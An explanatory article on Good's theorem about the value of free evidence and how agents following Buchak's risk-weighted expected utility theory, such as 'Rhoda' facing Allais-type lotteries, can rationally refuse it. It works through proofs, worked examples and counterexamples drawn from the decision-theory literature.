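# Refusing free evidence under risk-weighted expected utility

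## Why does expected utility theory say never to refuse free evidence?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain, says that an agent never has a good reason to refuse free evidence that may matter to a choice. By the agent's own estimate, learning the evidence first never makes the choice worse and often makes it better. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a rival, risk-weighted expected utility theory, for agents who care especially about how badly things might go. An agent who follows her theory can prefer to stay ignorant, and can even pay to do so. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in the theory. Their disagreement starts from the result in expected utility theory, a short theorem that depends on assumptions its slogan, "look before you leap", leaves out.

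### A decision about an umbrella

The philosopher Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, uses a walk to the shops as a running example. Someone has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are her options. Rain and dry weather are the states of the world, which she cannot control. Each option has a utility in each state, a number for how much she values the result of that option if that state is the actual one. Suppose, for illustration, that her utilities are these:

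| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

She also has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that obey the laws of probability. Let her credence in rain be 0.5. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by her credences in the states. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 7 = 6, and that of leaving it is 5. According to expected utility theory, she should choose an option with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

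Now suppose she can look at a weather forecast before she leaves. She thinks it equally likely to predict rain or dry weather. Her credence in rain is 0.8 conditional on a forecast of rain and 0.2 conditional on a forecast of dry weather. If she looks, she will update by conditionalization, which means her new credences will be her old ones conditional on what she has learned. After a forecast of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5.4 and leaving it has 2, so she will take it. After a forecast of dry weather, taking it has 6.6 and leaving it has 8, so she will leave it. Before she looks, the expected utility of looking is therefore 0.5 × 5.4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.7, which is 0.7 more than the 6 she expects from choosing straight away.

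The calculation takes the forecast's value in each state to be the utility of the option she will pick after seeing it. Pettigrew regards this definition of evidence's value, more than the theorem that follows from it, as the real contribution of the people who first worked on the subject.

### What makes evidence free

Information is free evidence when it costs nothing to get, it may bear on the choice, and the agent is certain to process it rationally.

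Evidence is free only if getting it has no cost of any kind. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, count money, time, lost opportunities and anything else the agent regards as a cost. The theory therefore doesn't require anyone to read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, because reading them takes time. Looking must also leave the options, the utilities and the state of the world unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

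For Ahmed and Salow, evidence is relevant as long as the agent cannot rule out that it matters to her choice. The requirement of rational processing is stricter. Before she looks at the evidence, the agent must be certain that she will conditionalize on what she learns and then pick an option that is best by her new credences.

Many ordinary reasons for not wanting to know fall outside this definition. People decline medical tests because they dread bad news or distrust doctors. A manager may prefer not to hear of a problem for which she would then be responsible. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography who would rather not find out first who the villain is, because knowing would spoil the novel. In all these cases the knowledge itself, or what comes with it, makes some outcome worse for the agent, and an expected utility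 maximizer can count that loss like any other. The theorem applies to cases without such losses, where the evidence affects only the agent's credences.

### The theorem and its proof

According to Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, an expected utility maximizer never lowers their expected utility by getting free evidence before deciding.

To prove it, let P be the agent's present credences and u(a, s) the utility of option a in state s. Let E range over the pieces of evidence she might receive. Assume that these form a partition, meaning that exactly one is true, and that she will learn which.

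1. On her present credences, the expected utility of option a is EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) · u(a, s). If she chooses now, she picks an option with the highest such value, so the value of choosing now is max_a EU(a).

2. After learning E, she values option a at EU(a | E) = Σ_s P(s | E) · u(a, s), and again picks the best. She does not yet know which E she will learn, so she weights each possibility by her credence in it. The value of looking first is Σ_E P(E) · max_a EU(a | E).

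3. Let a* be the option that she would pick now. Whatever E turns out to be, the best option given E is at least as good, given E, as a* is. Hence Σ_E P(E) · max_a EU(a | E) ≥ Σ_E P(E) · EU(a* | E).

4. Her credence in each state is the average of her conditional credences in it, that is, P(s) = Σ_E P(E) · P(s | E). It follows that the expected utility of any option is the average of its conditional expected utilities: EU(a) = Σ_E P(E) · EU(a | E). The right-hand side of the inequality in step 3 is therefore EU(a*), the value of choosing now.

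On one line, the argument is:

Σ_E P(E) · max_a EU(a | E) ≥ max_a Σ_E P(E) · EU(a | E) = max_a EU(a)

In other words, an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing among tax regimes to maximize total national net income. Instead of applying one regime nationwide, it could give each state whichever regime is best for that state. Everyone lives in exactly one state, and each state does at least as well as it would under any uniform regime, so the national total cannot fall. Looking at evidence lets an agent tailor her choice to E in the same way.

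Step 4 is the only step in the proof that depends on the choice of decision theory. Nobody will deny, for example, that the best option given E is at least as good, given E, as some other option. But step 4 requires the value of an option to be the average of its conditional values, as it is in the umbrella example, where 6 is the average of 5.4 and 6.6, and 5 is the average of 2 and 8. The proof fails at this step if a theory allows an option to be worth more or less overall than the average of what it is worth given each piece of evidence. Risk-weighted expected utility theory allows this, because its risk function replaces the plain weighting by credence.

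The theorem can also be reached through the Sure-Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made an axiom of his decision theory. According to this principle, a preference between two options depends only on the states in which their outcomes differ. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and also if he knew that the Republican would win. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. Pettigrew applies this reasoning to learning. If the agent learns that some proposition is true, then by her new credences the option she now picks is at least as good as the one she would have picked without looking. The same holds if she learns that the proposition is false. Since she would endorse looking in either case, she should endorse it beforehand. People whose preferences violate the principle, as the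 common choices in the Allais problem do, cannot rely on this argument.

The inequality is strict exactly when the agent gives positive credence to evidence after which a* would no longer be among her best options. If a* would remain among them whatever she learned, looking and not looking have equal expected utility, and she may do either. The theorem therefore implies that she may always look, and that she must look if she thinks the evidence might lead her to a better choice.

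Pettigrew explains why information can be worth paying for, even to someone who cares only about outcomes, by treating the opportunity to look as an addition to the menu. In the umbrella case, looking gives the walker a third option, "take the umbrella if and only if the forecast is for rain", which she could not carry out without looking. If the menu already contained every such conditional plan, evidence would have no value. Suppose a coin will be tossed twice and the menu has four bets, one for each way of combining two possible payoffs if the first toss lands heads with two possible payoffs if it lands tails. An agent offered this menu would pay nothing to see the first toss, since whatever she would do after seeing it is already available as a single bet.

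### True evidence can mislead

The theorem needs a proof because true information does not always put an agent in a better position to choose. Pettigrew gives an example in which someone knows that the weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and has a credence of one third in each.

| | Sunny | Windy | Rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay indoors | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go outdoors | 14 | 6 | 1 |

Staying in has an expected utility of 8 and going out has (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7, so she would stay in. Suppose it is windy, and she learns, truly, that it is either sunny or windy. Her expected utility for going out rises to (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so she goes out and gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have got by staying in. In this literature, misleading evidence is true evidence that leads the agent to an act that turns out worse than the one she would have chosen without it.

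Looking was still the better policy by the credences she had beforehand. Suppose the evidence tells her whether it is rainy. If it is sunny, she goes out and gets 14, which is 6 more than she would get by staying in. If it is windy, she goes out and gets 6, which is 2 less. If it is rainy, she stays in and gets 8. The average is (14 + 6 + 8)/3, or about 9.3, against 8 for choosing without the evidence. This average already includes the possible loss from being misled, and the possible gain from being well guided outweighs it. Good's theorem guarantees that this always happens for an expected utility maximizer, whatever her utilities and credences. But the guarantee covers only expectations. An agent may know that she will regret looking in some states, and if she gives those states more weight than their probabilities, she might choose not to look.

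### Origins

The question behind the theorem is why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to C. D. Broad in 1914 and to John Maynard Keynes, who found it "highly perplexing" in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. So the probability that a horse will win, given that a champion jockey will ride it, is just as correct as the probability given that fact and a hundred others.

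Frank Ramsey worked out an answer in the 1920s on two manuscript pages that he never published. As Skyrms describes the argument, Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the agent's best act against the probability of some unknown proposition. He argued that the curve bends upwards everywhere, so a straight line between two points on it lies above it. The line gives the value of deciding after an experiment, the curve gives the value of deciding now, and the gap between them is the value of the experiment. Ramsey also considered experiments that change the probability of the proposition without settling whether it is true.

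The first published version is by Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who spent the academic year 1929/30 at Cambridge. Her 1931 paper, *Why Do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?*, shows that a bettor with more information never has a smaller expected gain than one with less. Savage proved a form of the result in 1954. The statistician David Blackwell had already taken it further in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), which became the standard reference in economics. Good contributed a three-page note in 1967, replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had revived the old question as an objection to the logical view of probability. Good claimed little originality and cited partial forerunners, but not Ramsey's note, which Skyrms found in the archives only in 1986.

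### When an expected utility maximizer refuses

The proof is valid, so any refusal by an expected utility maximizer must come from the failure of one of its assumptions. Apart from the maximizing of expected utility itself, the main ones are these:

- The agent has a single precise credence in each proposition, and if there are infinitely many possibilities her credences add up across them in the usual way.
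- Looking leaves the options, the utilities and the states as they were, and neither looking nor choosing gives her news about the state beyond what the evidence contains.
- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, and she learns the true member of it.
- She is certain that she will conditionalize and then choose the best option by her new credences.
- She knows which decision awaits her, or will update on that as well when she finds out.

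A risk-weighted expected utility maximizer can refuse evidence even when everything on this list holds. The refusals described below have other causes, and they matter to the dispute because they limit how far "always look" can be used to test a decision theory.

Some failures involve agents whom others can predict. Schwarz imagines an agent who must choose between a black box and a white one, and who can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather has no bearing on what the boxes contain. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white one nothing. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black one nothing. The agent is 50% confident that the predictor expected her to look. If she does not look, she will take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If she looks, looking will persuade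 her that the predictor foresaw it, and she will take the black box, whose expected payoff by her present credences is only 50 cents. She therefore does better not to look.

Evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it, leads to similar refusals of free evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if the prediction was that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. An agent who follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box. If she could look inside it first, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. Skyrms points out that she will therefore decline to look, because someone who is going to take both boxes should expect the opaque one to be empty.

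#### Evidence that overlaps

Pettigrew gives another example, without any prediction, in which a man has a handkerchief in his pocket that is rose, teal or ochre. The agent's credence in each colour is one third, and she can ask him about it. If the handkerchief is rose or teal, he will answer "rose or teal". If it is ochre, he will answer "teal or ochre". Afterwards she can accept or decline a gamble that gains 3 units of utility if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it is not.

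If she doesn't ask, she declines the gamble, because its expected utility is (3 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and declining is worth 0. If she asks and conditionalizes on the answer, two colours remain, always including teal, and her credence in teal is 1/2. The gamble then has an expected utility of (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2, so she accepts it whichever answer she hears. Asking therefore amounts to accepting the gamble, which she values at −1/3 before asking, so she prefers not to ask.

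Every answer here is true, but the answers overlap. If the handkerchief is teal, both "rose or teal" and "teal or ochre" are true. This overlap breaks step 4 of the proof, because her credence in teal is 1/3 now but will be 1/2 whatever she hears, so any average of her possible later credences is 1/2 rather than 1/3.

An obvious reply is that she has processed the answer badly. She knows the man's rule for answering, and under it he says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. If she conditionalized on having heard the answer, and not just on its content, she would decline the gamble after "teal or ochre" and accept it after "rose or teal". The value of asking would then be (−2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1/3, so she should ask. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield has shown that updating this way is the best policy whenever evidence fails to form a partition. The reply seems right in the handkerchief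 case, where she can hear the words for herself.

The advice never to refuse free evidence is less clearly right when an agent cannot tell exactly what her evidence is. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example of Timothy Williamson's, an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. By glancing at it, she can locate the hand only to within one position on either side, so if it points to 53 she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. She can buy two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the position is odd and one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, she buys neither. If she looks while the hand is at 53, her credence in "even" rises to two thirds, because two of the three remaining positions are even, and she buys the bet on even, which loses. She would buy the losing bet at every other position too, and because she can foresee this, she will not look.

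She could escape the loss by reasoning that she receives the evidence "52, 53 or 54" only when the hand is at 53. But she would have to know that this is exactly the evidence she received, and she cannot learn that from a glance. Some epistemologists hold that people can always tell what their evidence is, so no one could be in her position. Ahmed and Salow do not try to settle this dispute. They argue that Good's theorem is not a platitude if it depends on a contested account of perception.

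The economist John Geanakoplos proved that the theorem still holds when the possible pieces of evidence don't form a partition, as long as they meet three weaker conditions, which Pettigrew sets out. First, the evidence must be true. Second, whatever the agent learns, she must also learn that she has learned at least that much. Third, any two possible pieces of evidence must be incompatible, or one must entail the other. The man's two answers about the handkerchief fail the third condition, because both allow that it is teal and neither entails the other.

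#### Doubt about one's own reasoning

The theorem requires the agent to be certain in advance that she will conditionalize, and actually doing so is not enough. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a reasonable person should not be certain of this. Whether someone will update correctly tomorrow is an empirical matter that depends on things like strokes, drugs and well-documented fallacies, and a person who has read the psychological literature has some evidence that she may update incorrectly.

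In Neth's example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can choose a safe bet worth $0, or bet on heads or tails for the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She now values each risky bet at −$0.50, so she would choose the safe one. She may see the first toss before choosing. If she conditionalizes on what she sees, her choice will not change. But she has credence ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 0.9 confident of tails on the second toss, and seeing tails would make her 0.9 confident of heads. She would then take a risky bet. The value of looking is therefore −ε/2, which is negative whenever ε is above zero.

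The evidence could never have helped in that example, so Neth adds a version in which it could. The coin now has an unknown bias, and whichever way the first toss lands, Ann's conditional credence that the second will land the same way is 2/3. Besides the safe bet, she can take a moderate bet that wins or loses $1, or a wild one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditionalizes after seeing the first toss, she takes the moderate bet on a repeat, which is worth 1/3 of a dollar by her current credences. If she overreacts and becomes so confident of a repeat that she takes the wild bet, her choice is worth −$2 by those same credences. (Neth puts the inflated confidence at 0.9, where the two bets tie, so it must be slightly higher for her to prefer the wild bet.) With a credence of ε in overreacting, the value of looking is (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. Choosing now is worth 0, so Ann should refuse to look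 if ε is greater than 1/7.

In both stories, Ann's doubt alone is enough to make looking unattractive, even if she always conditionalizes correctly. Neth suggests that the same doubt explains why some teachers grade without seeing names, some investors avoid checking their portfolios every day, and some patients skip a test because a small fluctuation might alarm them more than it should.

Whether this is a refusal of free evidence depends on the definition. Neth calls information free when it changes neither the available actions nor their utilities, and concludes that rational agents need not always accept free and relevant information. If evidence is free only when the agent is also certain she will process it rationally, Ann's is not free and the theorem stands. The difference is partly one of words, but Neth uses it to answer critics of rival theories, who often argue that expected utility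 theory guarantees the value of learning and the rivals do not. Neth argues that this comparison is fair only if everyone is certain they will reason well later.

#### Infinitely many possibilities

The structure of an agent's credences can also lead it to refuse free evidence. The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld studied when an agent would pay not to see cost-free data. In a passage that Neth quotes, they write that the only theory they know of that never allows this is Bayesian decision theory "with a single countably-additive proper prior". Each of the three adjectives excludes a type of agent who may refuse. "Single" excludes agents with imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions. "Proper" excludes those who start from weights that do not add up to 1, such as an even spread over the whole number line.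 "Countably additive" excludes those whose credences add up across finitely many possibilities but not across infinitely many.

A standard puzzle about randomly chosen numbers shows how the last of these leads to refusal. Suppose two people each pick a whole number, and the agent considers every number equally likely. Her credence in each number must then be 0, although she is certain that each person picks some number. By symmetry, her credence that the second number is larger than the first is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the second number is larger. Its expected value to her is −10 cents, so she declines.

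Suppose she sees the first number before she decides. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are as small or smaller and infinitely many are larger, so she becomes certain that the second number is larger and buys the bet. She knows beforehand that she will buy it. By her present credences, looking at the first number is therefore equivalent to buying a bet with an expected loss of 10 cents, and she would pay up to 10 cents to avoid seeing it. Step 4 of the proof fails again, because the bet is worth 40 cents to her given every possible first number but −10 cents overall. This cannot happen with finitely many possibilities, because the value of a bet is then always the average of its conditional values.

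## How does a risk-weighted expected utility maximizer come to refuse it?

Risk-weighted expected utility theory changes only the formula that the standard account uses to combine credences and utilities into the value of an option. An agent who follows it still has precise credences and utilities, and still conditionalizes on what she learns. But with the new formula she can refuse free evidence about something as simple as a lottery with a hundred tickets, even when no predictor is involved and she doesn't doubt her own reasoning.

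### The formula

An option's expected utility is an average of its utilities, but it can also be calculated in the way that Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) use to introduce the theory in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the agent is sure to do at least that well. It then goes through the other outcomes from worst to best, adding each one's improvement over the previous outcome, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. In the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home gives 0 in the rain and 10 in dry weather, each with a credence of 0.5, so its expected utility is 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Taking it gives 5 or 7, so its expected utility is 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Both values are the same as before.

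To get the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of an option, apply a risk function r to each of these probabilities. Suppose option a has utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ in states s₁ to sₙ. Let pₖ be the agent's credence that the true state is one of sₖ to sₙ, which means that she gets at least uₖ. Then:

EU(a) = u₁ + p₂ · (u₂ − u₁) + p₃ · (u₃ − u₂) + … + pₙ · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

REU(a) = u₁ + r(p₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ) · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

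The risk function r is increasing on [0, 1], with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the two formulas give the same result. If r is convex, so that its graph curves upwards, the agent is risk-avoidant. The literature's usual example is Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p². Since r(0.5) = 0.25, an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement to an option's value for her. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to Rhoda, and taking it is worth 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.5. She therefore favours taking it by 3 units, whereas an expected utility maximizer favours taking it by 1.

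Rearranging the formula gives each outcome a weight equal to r of the chance of doing at least that well, minus r of the chance of doing better. In any bet on a fair coin, Rhoda therefore gives the worse outcome a weight of 0.75 and the better one 0.25. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, Ahmed considers a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone with Rhoda's risk function values it at −1 + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5, so she would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. She would accept the bet if the loss were reduced by 67 cents, whereas the prize would have to rise by $2 to have the same effect.

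### What the risk function represents

Suppose someone prefers $5 for sure to a bet that pays $10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. In expected utility theory, the only explanation is that she values a second $5 less than the first. That may be true of some people, but another person might value every dollar equally and still prefer the sure $5 because she cares more about how badly the bet could go than how well. The risk function is meant to represent this attitude to risk.

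In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak distinguishes three attitudes that an agent has in this theory. The agent's utilities measure how much she values each outcome, and her credences measure how likely she thinks each state is. Her attitude to risk is how much weight she gives to what happens in the worse states compared with the better ones. Campbell-Moore and Salow say that the risk function, which represents this third attitude, describes how a person pursues her goals rather than what those goals are.

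Giving extra weight to bad outcomes is also different from thinking them more likely. In one of Buchak's examples, Rhoda can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A winning bet is worth 100, a losing bet 0, and not betting 50. Rhoda is as well informed about the coin as anyone else and has a credence of 0.5 in each side, but she values each bet at 25 because she gives extra weight to losing. An expected utility maximizer could not value both bets at 25, because that would require a credence of 0.25 in heads and 0.25 in tails, and the two must add up to 1.

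The economist John Quiggin proposed the formula before Buchak, in 1982, for lotteries with known probabilities. His theory is now called rank-dependent utility theory because an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the option's possible outcomes. Buchak describes her theory as a generalization of Quiggin's to subjective probabilities. Her theory also resembles the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, except that it treats gains and losses alike.

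Economists and psychologists have mostly used such theories to describe how people choose. Buchak argues that people who choose this way can be perfectly rational. She thinks expected utility maximizers are rational too, as are people with other risk functions. Her book also contains a theorem like Savage's. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, she can be represented as preferring options with higher REU, with a unique credence function, a unique risk function, and a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit.

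### Four lotteries

The best-known evidence that people choose in this way comes from a pair of decisions that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The agent holds one of the 100 tickets in a lottery and doesn't know its number. Campbell-Moore and Salow use this version, with smaller prizes than the usual millions:

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
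| Tickets 2–11 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Tickets 12–100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but prefer L4 to L3. L1 appeals to them partly because it is safe, and L3 has no such advantage over L4. But an expected utility maximizer cannot have both preferences. Exchanging L1 for L2 means losing 1,000 on ticket 1 and gaining 1,000 on tickets 2–11, and so does exchanging L3 for L4. In each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever lottery she picks, so if one exchange is worth making, the other must be too.

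Rhoda has both preferences. Her utilities equal the prizes, so L1 is worth 1,000 to her. With L2 she is certain of at least 0, and has a chance of 0.99 of getting at least 1,000 and a chance of 0.1 of getting 2,000. The values of the other three lotteries are:

REU(L2) = 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 980.1 + 10 = 990.1

REU(L3) = 0 + 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1

REU(L4) = 0 + 0.1² × 2,000 = 20

The exchange is bad for Rhoda in the first pair and good in the second because losing on ticket 1 matters more when the other tickets pay well. In L2, ticket 1 is the only ticket that pays nothing. The loss on it has a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, almost twice its probability, and lowers the gamble's value to her by 19.9 units of utility (utils). The gain on tickets 2–11 has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, a tenth of its probability, and adds 10 utils. In L3, 89 tickets already pay nothing. Making ticket 1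 pay nothing too lowers the value by only (0.11² − 0.1²) × 1,000 = 2.1 utils, while the gain on tickets 2–11 still adds 10.

Pettigrew argues, in a paper to which Buchak replies, that Rhoda is really an expected utility maximizer whose utility for a prize depends on the option that yields it. He finds the new utilities by multiplying each old one by the outcome's weight divided by its probability. In L2, the prize of 2,000 has a weight of 0.01 and a probability of 0.1, so its new utility is 200. The prize of 1,000 has a weight of 0.9701 and a probability of 0.89, so its new utility is 1,090. The ordinary expected utility of L2 is now 0.89 × 1,090 + 0.1 × 200 = 990.1, the same value Rhoda gives it.

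Buchak replies that such numbers don't measure anything recognizable as what the agent wants. In L2, for instance, the larger prize gets the lower utility. The order of the utilities also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Subtracting 1,000 from all of Rhoda's original utilities doesn't change her preferences. But if Pettigrew's method starts from the reduced utilities, the prize of 1,000 gets a new utility of 0 and the prize of 2,000 gets 100, which reverses their order.

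This dispute bears on whether Rhoda can refuse evidence that is really free. The reader avoids learning who the villain is because the knowledge would lower the utility of an outcome. If Buchak is right, learning about her ticket doesn't change the prizes' utilities for Rhoda, so a refusal needs a different explanation.

### The news that Rhoda turns down

Rhoda has to choose between L1 and L2. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her for free whether her ticket is among 1–11. If she declines, she will take L1, which is worth 1,000 to her.

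If she accepts and the answer is yes, her credence that she holds ticket 1 will be 1/11, and her credence that she holds one of tickets 2–11 will be 10/11. L1 will still be worth 1,000, but L2 will be worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, so she will take L2. If the answer is no, both lotteries pay 1,000 and it makes no difference which she picks. Her two policies therefore have these results:

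| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose without the news | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hear the news, then choose | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Hearing the news has the same results as taking L2. If Rhoda can predict her later choice, she values hearing the news at 990.1 and choosing without it at 1,000, so she declines to hear it.

She would also give something up to stay ignorant. Adding the same bonus to every outcome of an option raises its REU by that amount. If the news came with a bonus of 5 utils, hearing it would be worth 995.1 to her, and she would still decline. Only a bonus of more than 9.9 utils would make her prefer to listen. Similarly, if someone were about to tell her the answer anyway, she would give up as much as 9.9 utils to prevent it. Discussing an objection by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, Buchak agrees that Rhoda will forgo the news even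 when it comes with a "sweetener", as long as the sweetener is too small to make L2 better than L1.

Rhoda has no reason to avoid the same news if she is choosing between L3 and L4. If the ticket is among 1–11, she will take L4, which she preferred anyway, and if it is not, both lotteries pay nothing. But as Campbell-Moore and Salow point out, anyone who shares the common preferences will want to avoid the news in one of the two decisions. Given that the ticket is among 1–11, L1 and L3 are the same lottery, and so are L2 and L4, so someone who learns this cannot go on preferring L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. They will want to avoid the news in the decision where it would make them switch to the lottery they considered worse before hearing it.

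An expected utility maximizer, whom Buchak calls Eulalie, would accept the offer that Rhoda refuses. If her utilities are the same as Rhoda's, she values L2 at 0.89 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 1,090 and prefers it to L1. If she learns that her ticket is among 1–11, the value of L2 rises to about 1,818, and she still chooses it. Learning whether her ticket is among 1–11 before she chooses is worth 0.11 × 1,818 + 0.89 × 1,000, which is again 1,090. The information doesn't raise her expected utility, but it doesn't lower it either, so she would accept any bonus for looking, however small.

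Eulalie would also accept the news if she preferred L1. Suppose she has little use for a second 1,000, so that a prize of 2,000 has a utility of 1,050 for her. L2 is then worth 0.89 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,050 = 995, and she would choose L1. After learning that her ticket is among 1–11, she would value L2 at 10/11 × 1,050, or about 955, and would still choose L1. Whatever her utilities are, her choice depends on whether the gain on ten tickets makes up for the loss on one. The news multiplies the probabilities of the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it cannot change her choice.

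### Where Good's proof fails

The fourth step of Good's proof requires that the value of an option be the average of its values given each possible piece of evidence. For Rhoda, L2 is worth about 1,653 if her ticket is among 1–11 and 1,000 if it is not. Weighted by her credences of 0.11 and 0.89, these values average about 1,072. But L2 is worth only 990.1 to her overall, which is less than its value given either answer. She can therefore prefer L1 now, even though L2 is better than L1 given one answer and equally good given the other.

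The cause is the 89 tickets that pay 1,000 in both lotteries. Once Rhoda has ruled them out, the gain on tickets 2–11 has a weight of about 0.83 and the loss on ticket 1 about 0.17, so the gain counts almost five times as much as the loss. While they are still possible, the gain has a weight of 0.01 and the loss 0.0199, so the gain counts only about half as much. The balance changes because squaring reduces a chance of 10/11 by only one eleventh but a chance of 1/10 by nine tenths.

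Ahmed's review describes the same effect as a shift of weight between outcomes. Applied to L2, his reasoning starts with a lottery on tickets 1–11 alone, which is worth 1,653 to Rhoda, and then adds the 89 tickets that pay 1,000. This lowers the weight of the worst outcome from 0.17 to 0.02, which raises the lottery's value to her. But it also lowers the weight of the best outcome from 0.83 to 0.01, which reduces the value by more. For an expected utility maximizer, mixing a sure 1,000 with something worth more than 1,000 always gives something worth more than 1,000.

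Rhoda's refusal depends on her judging the offer by the prizes she might end up with. If she instead judged it by how satisfied she would be after hearing the answer, as a gamble between values of 1,653 and 1,000, its REU would be 1,000 + 0.11² × 653, or about 1,008, and she would want to listen. But ticket 1 would no longer count separately as the worst outcome, because its prize of 0 would already be included in the value of 1,653. In Buchak's theory, an agent applies r to her present credences in the final outcomes, so the possibility of ticket 1 keeps its full weight.

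Rhoda can refuse free evidence even when no option is safe. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, considers an agent with the same risk function who must choose between two lotteries, here labelled M1 and M2:

| | State 1 (credence 1/6) | State 2 (credence 1/3) | State 3 (credence 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| M2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Without further evidence, M1 is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28, to her, and M2 is worth −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so she would choose M1. A free experiment would tell her whether the true state is state 3. If it is, both lotteries pay 0. If it isn't, M1 is worth about 1.11 and M2 about 1.22, so she would switch to M2. Performing the experiment therefore gives her the same payoff in every state as choosing M2 now. She refuses it because, before the experiment, she values M2 less than M1.

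In this example the averaging step fails for both lotteries. The average of M1's values given the two possible results is about 0.56, twice M1's overall value to her. For M2 the average is about 0.61, more than four times its overall value. She refuses the experiment because M2's overall value falls proportionally further below its average than M1's does. If both had fallen short in the same proportion, M2 would have been the better lottery even before the experiment, and the experiment would have done no harm.

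Ye attributes the general explanation to the economist Peter Wakker. Suppose an agent prefers "a if E, otherwise c" to "b if E, otherwise c", but would prefer b to a if she knew E was true. If she finds out whether E is true before choosing, she will end up with "b if E, otherwise c". She now likes that option less, so she would rather not find out.

### The risk of being misled

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) explains such refusals by the risk that true evidence will be misleading. She argues that an agent may rationally refuse to look when the possible gains from evidence that is not misleading do not make up for this risk.

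In Rhoda's case, the news would mislead her if she held ticket 1. She would learn, correctly, that her ticket was among 1–11, and her credence in the false claim that it was among 2–11 would rise from 0.1 to 10/11. She would then switch to L2 and get nothing, instead of the 1,000 she would have got without asking. If she held one of tickets 2–11, the same news would lead her to switch and get 2,000 instead of 1,000. If she held any other ticket, the news would make no difference to what she got.

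Rhoda stands to gain or lose 1,000 utils by switching, and good guidance is ten times as likely as being misled. Weighted by probability alone, the gain is 100 utils and the loss is 10. But Rhoda gives the gain a weight of 0.01 and the loss a weight of 0.0199, so the chance of good guidance raises the value she puts on the news by 10 utils and the risk of being misled lowers it by 19.9. She would therefore give up as much as 9.9 utils to avoid the news.

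According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, almost any evidence that could change an agent's choice carries some risk of misleading her. Good's theorem guarantees that the possible benefits outweigh this risk for an expected utility maximizer, but it does not guarantee this for Rhoda. In a passage of her book that Ahmed quotes, Buchak writes that before the agent has looked, "this information is not worth the risk".

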